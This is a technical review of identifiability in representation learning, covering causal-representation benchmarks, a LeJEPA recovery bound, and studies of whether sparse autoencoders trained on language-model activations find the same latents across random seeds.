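Gamella and colleagues say the contrastive method failed because the real mapping does not meet the method's assumptions. For the other two methods, they think the cause is probably a combination of broken assumptions and failed training. They cannot rule out the network architectures or the limited amount of data. For the angles in the multiview test, the supervised check makes failed training the more likely explanation.

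The contrastive method also had trouble in training, and worked only when the random terms that generated the causes had a mean of zero. In theory, a nonzero mean is harmless as long as it doesn't push the lamp or the polarisers out of their range, because the mapping to the image can absorb a constant offset. Gamella and colleagues also used a slightly deeper image encoder than the original study. They report that preprocessing and architecture drastically affected some methods, whereas ordinary hyperparameters made little difference. The contrastive method's average recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 settings.

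The study does not explain why its CITRIS results varied. The highest score for a wrong cause averaged about 0.62 in the main experiment, but 0.207 in the hyperparameter search with the same number of latents, batch size and learning rate.

Methods often lacked public, documented and tested code, so Gamella and colleagues favoured those whose code they could obtain. They needed help from the original researchers to run the first two methods. Before using the tunnel data, they reproduced synthetic experiments from the original studies. The multiview method and CITRIS still fell short on new data, even data from a simple noise-free simulator.

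A uniqueness theorem can also apply exactly even when the data give training too little signal to find the solution. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) took two Gaussian latents and rotated each point around the centre by an angle that depended on its distance from the centre. This rotation scrambles the latents but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They used a piecewise linear version, which changes the distribution only slightly and for which a theorem guarantees uniqueness up to a linear map.

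They then started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, and training moved it away to a simple rotation of the data. The true solution fits the data hardly any better than the simple one, so the model's bias towards simple functions determined the result, and more or better training would not help.

### A bound on the recovery error

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) also proves a result for training runs that fall short of the best possible solution, while most uniqueness theorems describe only that solution. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. One part of the loss pulls the encoder's outputs for each pair together, and the other pushes the distribution of all outputs towards a standard Gaussian, which stops the encoder from giving every observation the same output.

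The theorem assumes that the true latents are independent and standard normal, and that each changes between the two observations according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η,

where η is independent standard normal noise and ρ is a correlation between 0 and 1. The function that turns latents into observations can be highly nonlinear, as long as some encoder can undo it. The loss is then lowest only when the outputs are the true latents, up to a rotation or reflection.

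This works because nonlinear functions of a latent are less predictable across the pair than linear ones. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation between the two observations is 0.9 for a linear output, 0.81 for a purely quadratic one, and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any nonlinear part therefore raises the loss.

The bound on the recovery error uses two quantities from a training run. The alignment gap δ is the amount by which the first part of the loss exceeds its lowest possible value for outputs with the same total variance. The whitening error ε measures how far the outputs are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), the average squared distance between the outputs and the best rotation of the true latents is at most

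D + (ε + D)².

For example, with ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.0095 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12. Eight latents have a total variance of 8, so the error is at most about 1.5% of it. A computer has checked the proofs, assuming some standard mathematical results.

The bound applies wherever a run stops, even if it is stuck or still improving. But δ depends on ρ, a property of the hidden process that must be known or estimated, and the correlation between a run's outputs gives only a lower limit on ρ. Both δ and ε must also be measured on enough fresh data. Klindt and colleagues attribute a few apparent violations of the bound to sampling error.

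### Recovery scores and their limits

In synthetic tests with 2 to 2,048 latents, a linear function of LeJEPA's outputs predicted the true latents with an R² above 0.999 in every case. The conditions were favourable, because the encoder's architecture matched the inverse of the function that generated the data and every training step used new data. LeJEPA also recovered two latents scrambled by a distance-dependent rotation like the one that defeated the autoencoder, because the pairs provided information missing from the distribution of single observations.

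These scores are not comparable with the MCC on the tunnel, because linear mixing of the latents can lower the MCC but does not affect this R².

With 4,096 latents, R² fell to 0.663, below the 0.768 from a linear function of the raw observations. The batch size of 256 was too small to estimate how 4,096 outputs vary together, and raising it to 1,024 brought R² back to 0.9994. The problem was also visible in the training loss, whose alignment term stayed at about five times its usual value.

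Recovery weakened more seriously when the data did not meet the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution with ρ of at least 0.9, R² was about 0.95. They then used pairs of frames from an arm that a trained controller was moving towards targets:

| Frames between the two images | R² for outputs predicted from angles | R² for shoulder angle predicted from outputs | R² for wrist angle predicted from outputs |
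|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they give the encoder little to learn from. At every spacing, the joint angles were not Gaussian and the two joints changed at different rates. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among the processes they consider, only Gaussian latents guarantee that every best solution is a linear function of the truth. With other distributions, a perfectly trained encoder can therefore distort the latents, and the recovery bound does not apply. The second part of the loss can be replaced here by a requirement that the outputs be uncorrelated with variance 1.

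Part of the drop may come from the test, because Klindt and colleagues scored all the encoders on images with Gaussian joint angles, which differ from the poses the controller produced. They suggest collecting training data with movements closer to a random walk, which would better match the theorem's assumptions.

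## Sparse autoencoders retrained on language models

In the optical experiment, a computer set the true causes. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers retrain an SAE from a different random seed and check whether the same latents appear again. Published results range from 30% of latents shared between runs to an average similarity of about 0.8. Part of this gap comes from differences in how researchers measure agreement.

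### Latents that two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on activations from the sixth MLP of the language model Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

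Ghosh and colleagues took their rule for strict matches from this study. A latent counts as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most 46 degrees. By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents, and Paulo and Belrose call the rest orphans.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

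Seven further runs on Pythia-160M brought the total to nine SAEs. On average, 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, so some latents reappear far more reliably than others. The share of unique latents fell slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unique no matter how many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

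Many orphans have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted when the latent would activate. One orphan activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and activated on characters inside longer words.

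Wider SAEs and larger values of k lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it. The overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active latents, and both increased the overlap.

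Shared starting weights can make SAEs look more alike. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. An earlier study matched latents between neighbouring layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### An average similarity and a share above a threshold

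Song and colleagues reported much higher figures for agreement between runs of their TopK SAEs, with an MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. The MCC is an average similarity, whereas the 42% is the share of latents above a similarity threshold, so neither number determines the other. If 60% of latents match perfectly and the rest match at 0.2, the average is 0.68 and the share above 0.7 is 60%. If every latent matches at 0.68, the average is the same but the share is zero.

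The difference can be large. The BatchTopK SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2.2% of its latents with the reference SAE, although the matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.454. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the average similarity, the share of latents with a match above 0.7, and a stricter share that also accounts for the encoder.

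Song and colleagues' published counts allow a rough estimate of how many matched pairs had a decoder similarity above 0.7. For their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, 83% of the pairs were above 0.58, and the average over all pairs was 0.82. The share above 0.7 therefore lies between about 54% and 83%. Paulo and Belrose's rule also requires the encoders to agree, which lowers their figure, but the two sets of runs probably differed as well.

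In a third set of runs, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is also the average share of one run's latents that reappear in another run, so it is more comparable to the 42% than to the 0.82.

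| Study | Activations | Latents | Training tokens | Agreement between TopK runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | 8 billion | 42% shared by encoder and decoder |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 500 million | average decoder similarity 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 500 million | average decoder similarity 0.79 |
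| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 75% found again by decoder alone |

Paulo and Belrose found less agreement on Pythia-160M than Song and colleagues did, even though they trained on 16 times as many tokens, so shorter training cannot explain the difference. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were also twice as wide and were trained on the output of an MLP, while the other studies in the table used the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

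Agreement also depends on k. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640 and reported the setting with the highest agreement, which on Pythia-160M was 20, the smallest value they tried. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement falls as k rises. On GPT-2, the share of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80. The 0.82 is therefore the best result from a range of settings, and a researcher who chose k for better reconstruction should expect less agreement.

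Width has no consistent effect in the broader comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues. They call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 14% to 5% in layer 4. On Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, the unstable share stayed below 5% at every layer and width they tested. The low overlap on Llama 3 8B therefore does not show that agreement always gets worse in larger models.

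### The score of a random dictionary

Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's activations, practically never have a similarity of 0.7, so chance adds nothing to the shares above. It does add to an average. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, and the best match among m random directions is roughly

√(2 log m / n).

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this is 0.16, far below the 0.82 for TopK. Liu calculates the exact baseline from the distribution of inner products between random unit vectors, and the result agrees with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%.

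*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score random dictionaries get on the same measure. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised agreement, as it did in Liu's runs.

The study also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run can affect all eight comparisons. Treating the pairs as 36 independent measurements would make the average look more certain than it is.

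### Whether L1 or TopK models agree more

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its GPT-2 SAEs were robust to a change of seed, although the seed also changed which text they trained on. Paulo and Belrose later found that, on GPT-2, L1-trained SAEs overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found more overlap with TopK, but a more recent comparison in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) again found more with L1.

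| Comparison | Measure | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | average decoder similarity | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | average decoder similarity | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues, Pythia-160M, about 32 active latents | average decoder similarity | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, 62 and 64 active latents | share of stable latents | 81% | 52% |

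Choi and colleagues and Song and colleagues both used Pythia-160M and both averaged the similarity of matched decoder directions, so the measure does not explain their conflicting results. The training of the L1 models is a more likely reason. Song and colleagues did not match the number of active latents between designs. They chose the L1 penalty that gave the highest agreement, which on Pythia-160M was the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have raised agreement further.

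Their L1 models also had many latents that were dead or rarely active. A dead latent learns nothing from the data, so it matches the other run only about as well as chance. But dead latents probably don't explain the whole drop, since they would have to make up nearly 60% of the dictionary to lower the average from 0.90 to 0.47 on their own. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss that gives dead latents a training signal, and only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser L1 model were unstable.

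The L1 models reconstruct less well than the TopK models at the same sparsity. In the GPT-2 comparison in the table, explained variance was 0.833 for L1 and 0.892 for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. However, their L1 model with 91 active latents had nearly the same explained variance as their TopK model with 32 (0.856 and 0.862), and a larger share of its latents were stable (76% compared with 62%). Worse reconstruction therefore does not fully account for L1's greater stability on GPT-2.

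Runs can agree on a wrong answer, so the L1 dictionaries' greater agreement does not mean they are more accurate. Duplicates could also raise L1's agreement score, because near-copies of a common feature are easy to match between runs. Choi and colleagues found many duplicated latents in L1 SAEs. In a test of their own method, a version with thousands of duplicates scored high on agreement, but its score fell when they removed the duplicates.

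Other evidence from Choi and colleagues suggests that L1 SAEs sometimes recover the true atoms better than TopK SAEs. On synthetic data with 6,144 true atoms in 768 dimensions and about 60 active at a time, L1 SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 with the true atoms, compared with 0.81 for TopK. With 9,216 atoms, the scores were 0.78 for L1 and 0.23 for TopK. All the true weights in this data were positive, which suits a ReLU. In Song and colleagues' experiment with 16 atoms, where L1 did much worse than TopK, half of the weights were negative.

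### Runs that find the truth and still disagree

Runs can also disagree when each has recovered the true features. In Song and colleagues' test with 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 between runs. They had learned several near-copies of many features, and different seeds produced different sets of copies.

Suppose the true features are a and b, at right angles, and each SAE has four latents. One run learns a, a, b, b and the other learns a, a, a, b. Both runs learn both features, so each has an MCC of 1 with the true features. But when the two runs are compared with each other, the one-to-one matching has to pair one b with an a, and their similarity is 0. The MCC between the runs is therefore 0.75, even though every latent in both runs is a true feature.

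Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, without requiring a one-to-one matching, would give a score of 1 in this example. On language models, the two methods give almost the same result. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share with both, and Gerasimov and colleagues' two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Differences in the number of copies therefore explain little of the disagreement between TopK runs on language models.

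An SAE with too few latents has a different problem. With 800 true features and 80 latents, Song and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. The 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because any direction has a fairly close neighbour among 800 features. In a similar experiment with 20-dimensional data, the MCC with the true features was 0.74, and a dictionary of 80 random directions would have scored about 0.67.

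In that experiment, Song and colleagues also divided the true features into groups and drew each data point from a single group. Going from one group to 100 increased agreement between runs, raising their MCC from 0.62 to 0.67, but did not improve recovery of the true features, for which the MCC stayed at about 0.74.

Common features take up more than their share of latents, so a single SAE can have several nearly identical latents for each common feature and none for many rare ones. Song and colleagues expect this in language models, where a few concepts are very common and many are rare.

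Agreement still tends to rise with recovery, with a correlation of 0.90 when Choi and colleagues compared seven methods in 16 synthetic settings. But some settings were much harder than others, and a hard setting lowers both scores. So the correlation is weaker evidence about which of two SAEs trained on the same language model has better recovery.

### What unstable latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 runs to estimate each latent's chance of reappearing. For most latents, that chance was close to 0 or 1. In the main GPT-2 setting, they classified 45% to 52% of latents as stable and 8% to 10% as unstable.

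Unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Song and colleagues also found that rarer latents agree less between runs. The pattern is less clear in Paulo and Belrose's results, where all nine SAEs shared the latents that activated most often, but many orphans activated more often than the average shared latent.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain most of the instability on GPT-2. In a training run of 1 billion tokens, a latent that activates at the average rate of 0.18% of tokens has about 1.8 million examples to learn from, though some unstable latents activate less often.

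Unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable latents and, separately, a set of unstable latents four times as large. Unstable latents fire less often, but the larger set more than made up for this, since 4 × 0.18% is 0.72%, compared with 0.44% for the stable set. Even so, removing the stable latents reduced explained variance much more than removing the unstable ones, which reduced it only slightly. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern.

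Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions of 50 stable and 50 unstable latents, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of the 100.

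A good description is not evidence that a latent will reappear when the SAE is retrained, though. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few latents were stable, but their automatically generated descriptions could still score highly.

### A subspace that reappears without its directions

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear across runs, but the unstable latents of different runs span much the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured almost as much of a second run's unstable latents as the second run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run also worked almost as well on another. This suggests that different runs divide the same region of activation space differently.

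The region is fairly large. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. For unstable latents it was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. All the runs trained on the same activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Some overlap between runs would therefore be likely even if the unstable latents did not represent any real features.

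Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions to show how a shared subspace could produce instability. Of its 100 features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of 8 features, each with strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing.

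Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary fails the spark condition and the uniqueness theorem does not apply. The example therefore falls under the first of the five questions, about the assumptions. The true directions still fit the data somewhat better than rotated ones. A point with one feature from the plane and seven others needs 8 latents if the learned directions are correct. If they are rotated, an exact reconstruction generally needs two latents for the part in the plane, or 9 in total, which is more than the SAE can use. But rotation adds little reconstruction error, because one of the 20 directions in the plane is usually close to the feature.

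Gerasimov and colleagues used such points to recover some of the missing features. They selected points with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and grouped what was left into clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. The data therefore contained information about these features that training had not used. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane. When they put the improved directions back into the SAE and retrained its encoder, explained variance did not improve.

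A rotation within the plane doesn't explain the 25% either. Two random directions in a plane are within 46 degrees of each other about a quarter of the time. If each run had 20 latents pointing in random directions in the plane, the chance that none of them came that close to a given latent from another run would be about 0.3%, so nearly all the latents would count as reappearing. Many of the learned latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, for example by mixing in other features. But in a subspace with 50 or more dimensions, two random sets of directions would almost never match at 0.7, so a free choice of directions could explain the instability in GPT-2 better than it does in this example.

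### A dictionary built from pooled stable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also used their repeated runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs and removed any direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that had reappeared most often across the runs and trained it for about 2 million more tokens.

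A modest number of source runs was enough to give the new SAE far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one, with almost the same explained variance. It also did about as well as the ordinary SAE on standard tests. The average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the score for detecting a concept with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Two tests that remove selected latents gave slightly lower scores, 0.258 instead of 0.269 and 0.090 instead of 0.107.

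An SAE built from the directions that had reappeared least often did much worse. After the same brief training, it explained less variance than an SAE that started from random weights.

The additional training also made some of the selected latents less stable. In the example that Gerasimov and colleagues plotted, every selected direction had at least about a 0.3 chance of reappearing in another run before this training, but some fell below that afterwards. Lowering the loss moved these latents towards directions that other runs seldom find, so those directions must help somewhat with reconstruction.

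Pooling requires several complete training runs to produce one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the pooled dictionary's stability by comparing its latents with those of ordinary runs. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate groups of runs and compare them.

### Local optima, a choice of basis or too little training

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss, which is nonconvex and has many local optima. But a nonconvex loss does not have to produce disagreement, since the smoothed loss for complete dictionaries is also nonconvex, and under the theorem's assumptions all its minima lie close to true atoms. For local optima to explain the results, the SAE loss must have minima with different features, and the seed must determine which one a run reaches.

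The pooled dictionary gives some evidence about how good those minima are. Replacing the unstable latents of ordinary runs with stable ones left explained variance almost unchanged. If the unstable latents had made those runs stop at clearly worse solutions, reconstruction should have improved. Many dictionaries may therefore reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the loss would barely distinguish between them. However, the tuning was brief, and a longer run might have found a larger improvement.

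Too little training explains part of the disagreement. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The stable share of latents was still growing slowly at the end, so more training would probably make some of the latents that reappear only occasionally more reliable. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, even with ten times as much training as in the main experiment. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain these latents, unless they improve extremely slowly.

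A choice of basis within a shared subspace best fits this remaining 8%. It would explain why the directions change from run to run but their span does not, and why changing them has little effect on reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for every unstable latent, and their synthetic example shows that latents can be unstable even when the loss slightly favours the true directions. This explanation could account for the much larger share of orphans that Paulo and Belrose found only if the same pattern holds for MLP outputs and wider SAEs, which nobody has tested in the same way.

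Two trained dictionaries may differ because the choice of basis is free or because training reached separate local optima. To test which, a researcher could match the latents of the two runs and gradually move the unmatched ones from their directions in the first run to those in the second, refitting the codes at each step. If the loss stayed flat, the runs would differ only in their choice of basis. If it rose and then fell, they would probably be in separate minima, although a curved path between them might avoid the rise.

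## Sparse autoencoders redesigned to give the same answer twice

Several research groups have redesigned SAEs so that retraining gives more consistent results. Each redesign also tests an explanation for why runs disagree. For example, if runs agree once codes can be negative, then requiring non-negative codes was probably part of the problem. But a constraint can also push every run towards the same wrong dictionary.

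### Three obstacles and a change for each

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, name three obstacles to agreement between TopK SAEs.

If codes cannot be negative, a feature that varies in both directions needs two latents with nearly opposite atoms. The redesigned autoencoder allows negative codes by using AbsTopK, a rule from earlier work that keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

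Atoms used together may also be too similar. If two atoms are almost parallel, a tiny change in the data point can shift most of the weight from one to the other. Nelson and colleagues penalize overlap between atoms that the encoder is likely to use together.

The last obstacle is the encoder, which has only one linear step before it selects the active latents. They replace it with a loop that starts from z = 0 and repeats

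z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(y − b))

five times. The first pass is an ordinary encoder. The learned matrix S then lets later passes correct for overlap between the atoms chosen so far.

### One dictionary, two sets of codes

Most of the stability scores in the previous section compare only dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have exactly the same dictionary and still give different codes. Suppose the dictionary contains these four atoms in a plane:

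(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894).

One encoder can represent the point (1, 1) with the first two atoms, each with weight 1. Another can use the last two, each with weight 0.745. Both use two latents and reconstruct the point perfectly.

For every k ≥ 2, the theorem constructs a dictionary of this kind and shows that for any continuous encoder, there is a different encoder that is equally accurate. This dictionary fails the spark condition, so the result does not contradict Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. The result also does not show that trained SAEs learn such dictionaries.

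Nelson and colleagues measure agreement between codes by first matching the atoms of two runs. For each input, they then divide the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. If each run has 40 active latents, a score of 0.40 means the runs share about 23.

### Restricted isometry

The spark condition says that different sparse codes give different data points. With imperfect reconstruction, the points also need to be far enough apart to distinguish. The restricted isometry property guarantees this. A dictionary D has the property at level δ if

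(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every k-sparse code z. For two unit-length atoms with a similarity of 0.6, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but the data point it produces has a squared length of only 0.8. The ratio is 0.4, so δ must be at least 0.6.

Nobody can check this directly for a large dictionary because there are too many combinations of atoms, about 3 × 10⁹⁶ with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. Nelson and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition that covers only combinations that occur in the data. For two independently drawn inputs, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only atoms active in at least one of them. The condition uses two inputs because the difference between two k-sparse codes can involve up to 2k atoms.

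Their training penalty is simpler. For each input, it takes the 2k atoms with the largest encoder values and computes

(1/2k) · Σ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩²,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different atoms. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.10. A low value does not guarantee the condition, since the penalty is an average and the condition concerns the worst case. If two of the 80 atoms were identical, the condition would fail completely, but that pair would add only 0.025 to the penalty.

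### The near-uniqueness theorem

The theorem compares two SAEs with the same number of atoms and the same k. It makes these assumptions about both:

- The reconstruction error is at most ε for every input, and ε is below an explicit limit.
- The weaker isometry condition holds at some level δ below 1.
- Every atom is the only one shared by some pair of combinations in the data, and any two atoms also appear in separate combinations with no atom in common.
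- Within each combination, the codes vary in all k dimensions instead of lying on a thinner surface.
- The data are bounded, and each code is the best possible one for its chosen atoms.

The dictionaries and codes are then the same except for order and sign, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ε. In the proof, each combination of atoms spans a flat patch of the data space. Low reconstruction error forces each patch of one SAE to lie close to a patch of the other, and intersecting two patches isolates a single atom. Hillar and Sommer also used intersections to identify single atoms from groups.

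Nelson and colleagues later checked the main argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They found that their original assumption about variation in the codes was too weak, and replaced it. They also found that the proof needs neither the separate combinations nor the best possible codes.

For k = 40 and inputs of length 1, the limit on ε requires an error below about 0.7% of the input's length, even in the best case. Their most accurate SAE for Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 38%. The theorem explains why better reconstruction could eventually lead to agreement, but it does not cover any SAE they trained on real activations.

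The theorem is about agreement between SAEs, but it could also apply to whether an SAE is close to the truth. The proof does not depend on how the encoder computes the codes, so the true dictionary and its codes could replace one SAE if they met the theorem's conditions. Any SAE that also met those conditions would then be close to the truth. For a language model, nobody can check whether the true features meet the conditions.

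### The synthetic test separates the causes

Nelson and colleagues first tested their changes on noiseless data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of 40 atoms with positive and negative weights. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above. Dictionary similarity is the MCC between runs. The last column shows the agreement when orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower step-by-step solver, computes the codes from the learned dictionaries.

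| Model | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code agreement, own encoder | Code agreement, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| with signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Allowing negative codes accounts for most of the improvement in the dictionary. This change suited the data, because about half of the true weights were negative.

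Two runs with signed codes still shared only about 26 of 40 active latents per input. When matching pursuit replaced the encoders and the dictionaries stayed the same, the runs shared about 38. The dictionaries therefore determined nearly the same codes, but the encoders could not compute them. The five-step encoder removed almost all of the remaining disagreement.

These scores measure only how well the runs agree with one another, although the true dictionary is known. The final model's near-zero error is still good indirect evidence that it recovered the true dictionary, because a wrong one could hardly reconstruct the data almost exactly with 40 atoms per point.

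In a harder version, the true atoms formed clusters and overlapped more. The overlap penalty raised dictionary similarity from 0.804 to 0.843 and lowered the measured overlap from 0.229 to 0.095. Adding the five-step encoder raised similarity to 0.932 and cut the squared error from 0.319 to 0.040, but the overlap rose back to 0.230. The true atoms probably overlap about that much, since this model fits the data far better. If so, the penalty alone made runs agree more by spreading the learned atoms further apart than the true ones. Comparing each run with the true dictionary would settle this.

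### The amortisation gap

Finding the best sparse code separately for every input is slow, so an SAE trains one encoder to do it for all inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder always has this gap when the dictionary is overcomplete and the encoder must handle every code with up to k active atoms, where k is at least 2.

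The proof concerns what each latent receives before the ReLU. When atom 1 is active alone with strength 1, latent 1 must receive exactly 1. When atoms 1 and 2 are both active, latent 1 must still receive 1, so atom 2 must contribute nothing to it. The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond only to its own atom. With m atoms, that requires m independent measurements of the data point, but the encoder receives only n numbers, and n is smaller than m.

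The theorem only rules out an encoder that produces perfect codes for every possible input. An encoder can still be almost right on typical inputs, so the size of the gap has to be measured. O'Neill and colleagues measured it using 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with 3 atoms active at a time. They compared the SAE with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, which has an extra hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which optimises each code separately.

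With encoders trained directly on the true codes, the widest MLP's MCC was about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. The gap was slightly bigger in a larger test with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions. With the true dictionary supplied but not the codes, the MLP was again better than the SAE, and optimising each code separately was best.

In the most relevant test, the models had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the SAE, while the MLP did only slightly better than the SAE. Sparse coding and the MLP both recovered the true dictionary about 10% better than the SAE. So training with a simple encoder can also produce worse dictionary atoms, even though the theorem concerns only the codes.

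Sparse coding may have done better partly because half of the true weights were negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative values. A code with every positive weight right and zeros in place of the negative ones would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true code. The MLP cannot output negative values either, so its better dictionary is clearer evidence that the encoder matters.

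O'Neill and colleagues also trained the three methods on GPT-2 activations. A language model's descriptions of MLP latents had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE and for sparse coding. They did not test whether the latents reappeared with other seeds.

### On real activations, the better encoder reduces agreement

Nelson and colleagues repeated their comparison on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a vision model. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, with 40 active per input.

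| Model | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code agreement | DINOv2: squared error | DINOv2: dictionary similarity | DINOv2: code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| with signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
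| with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

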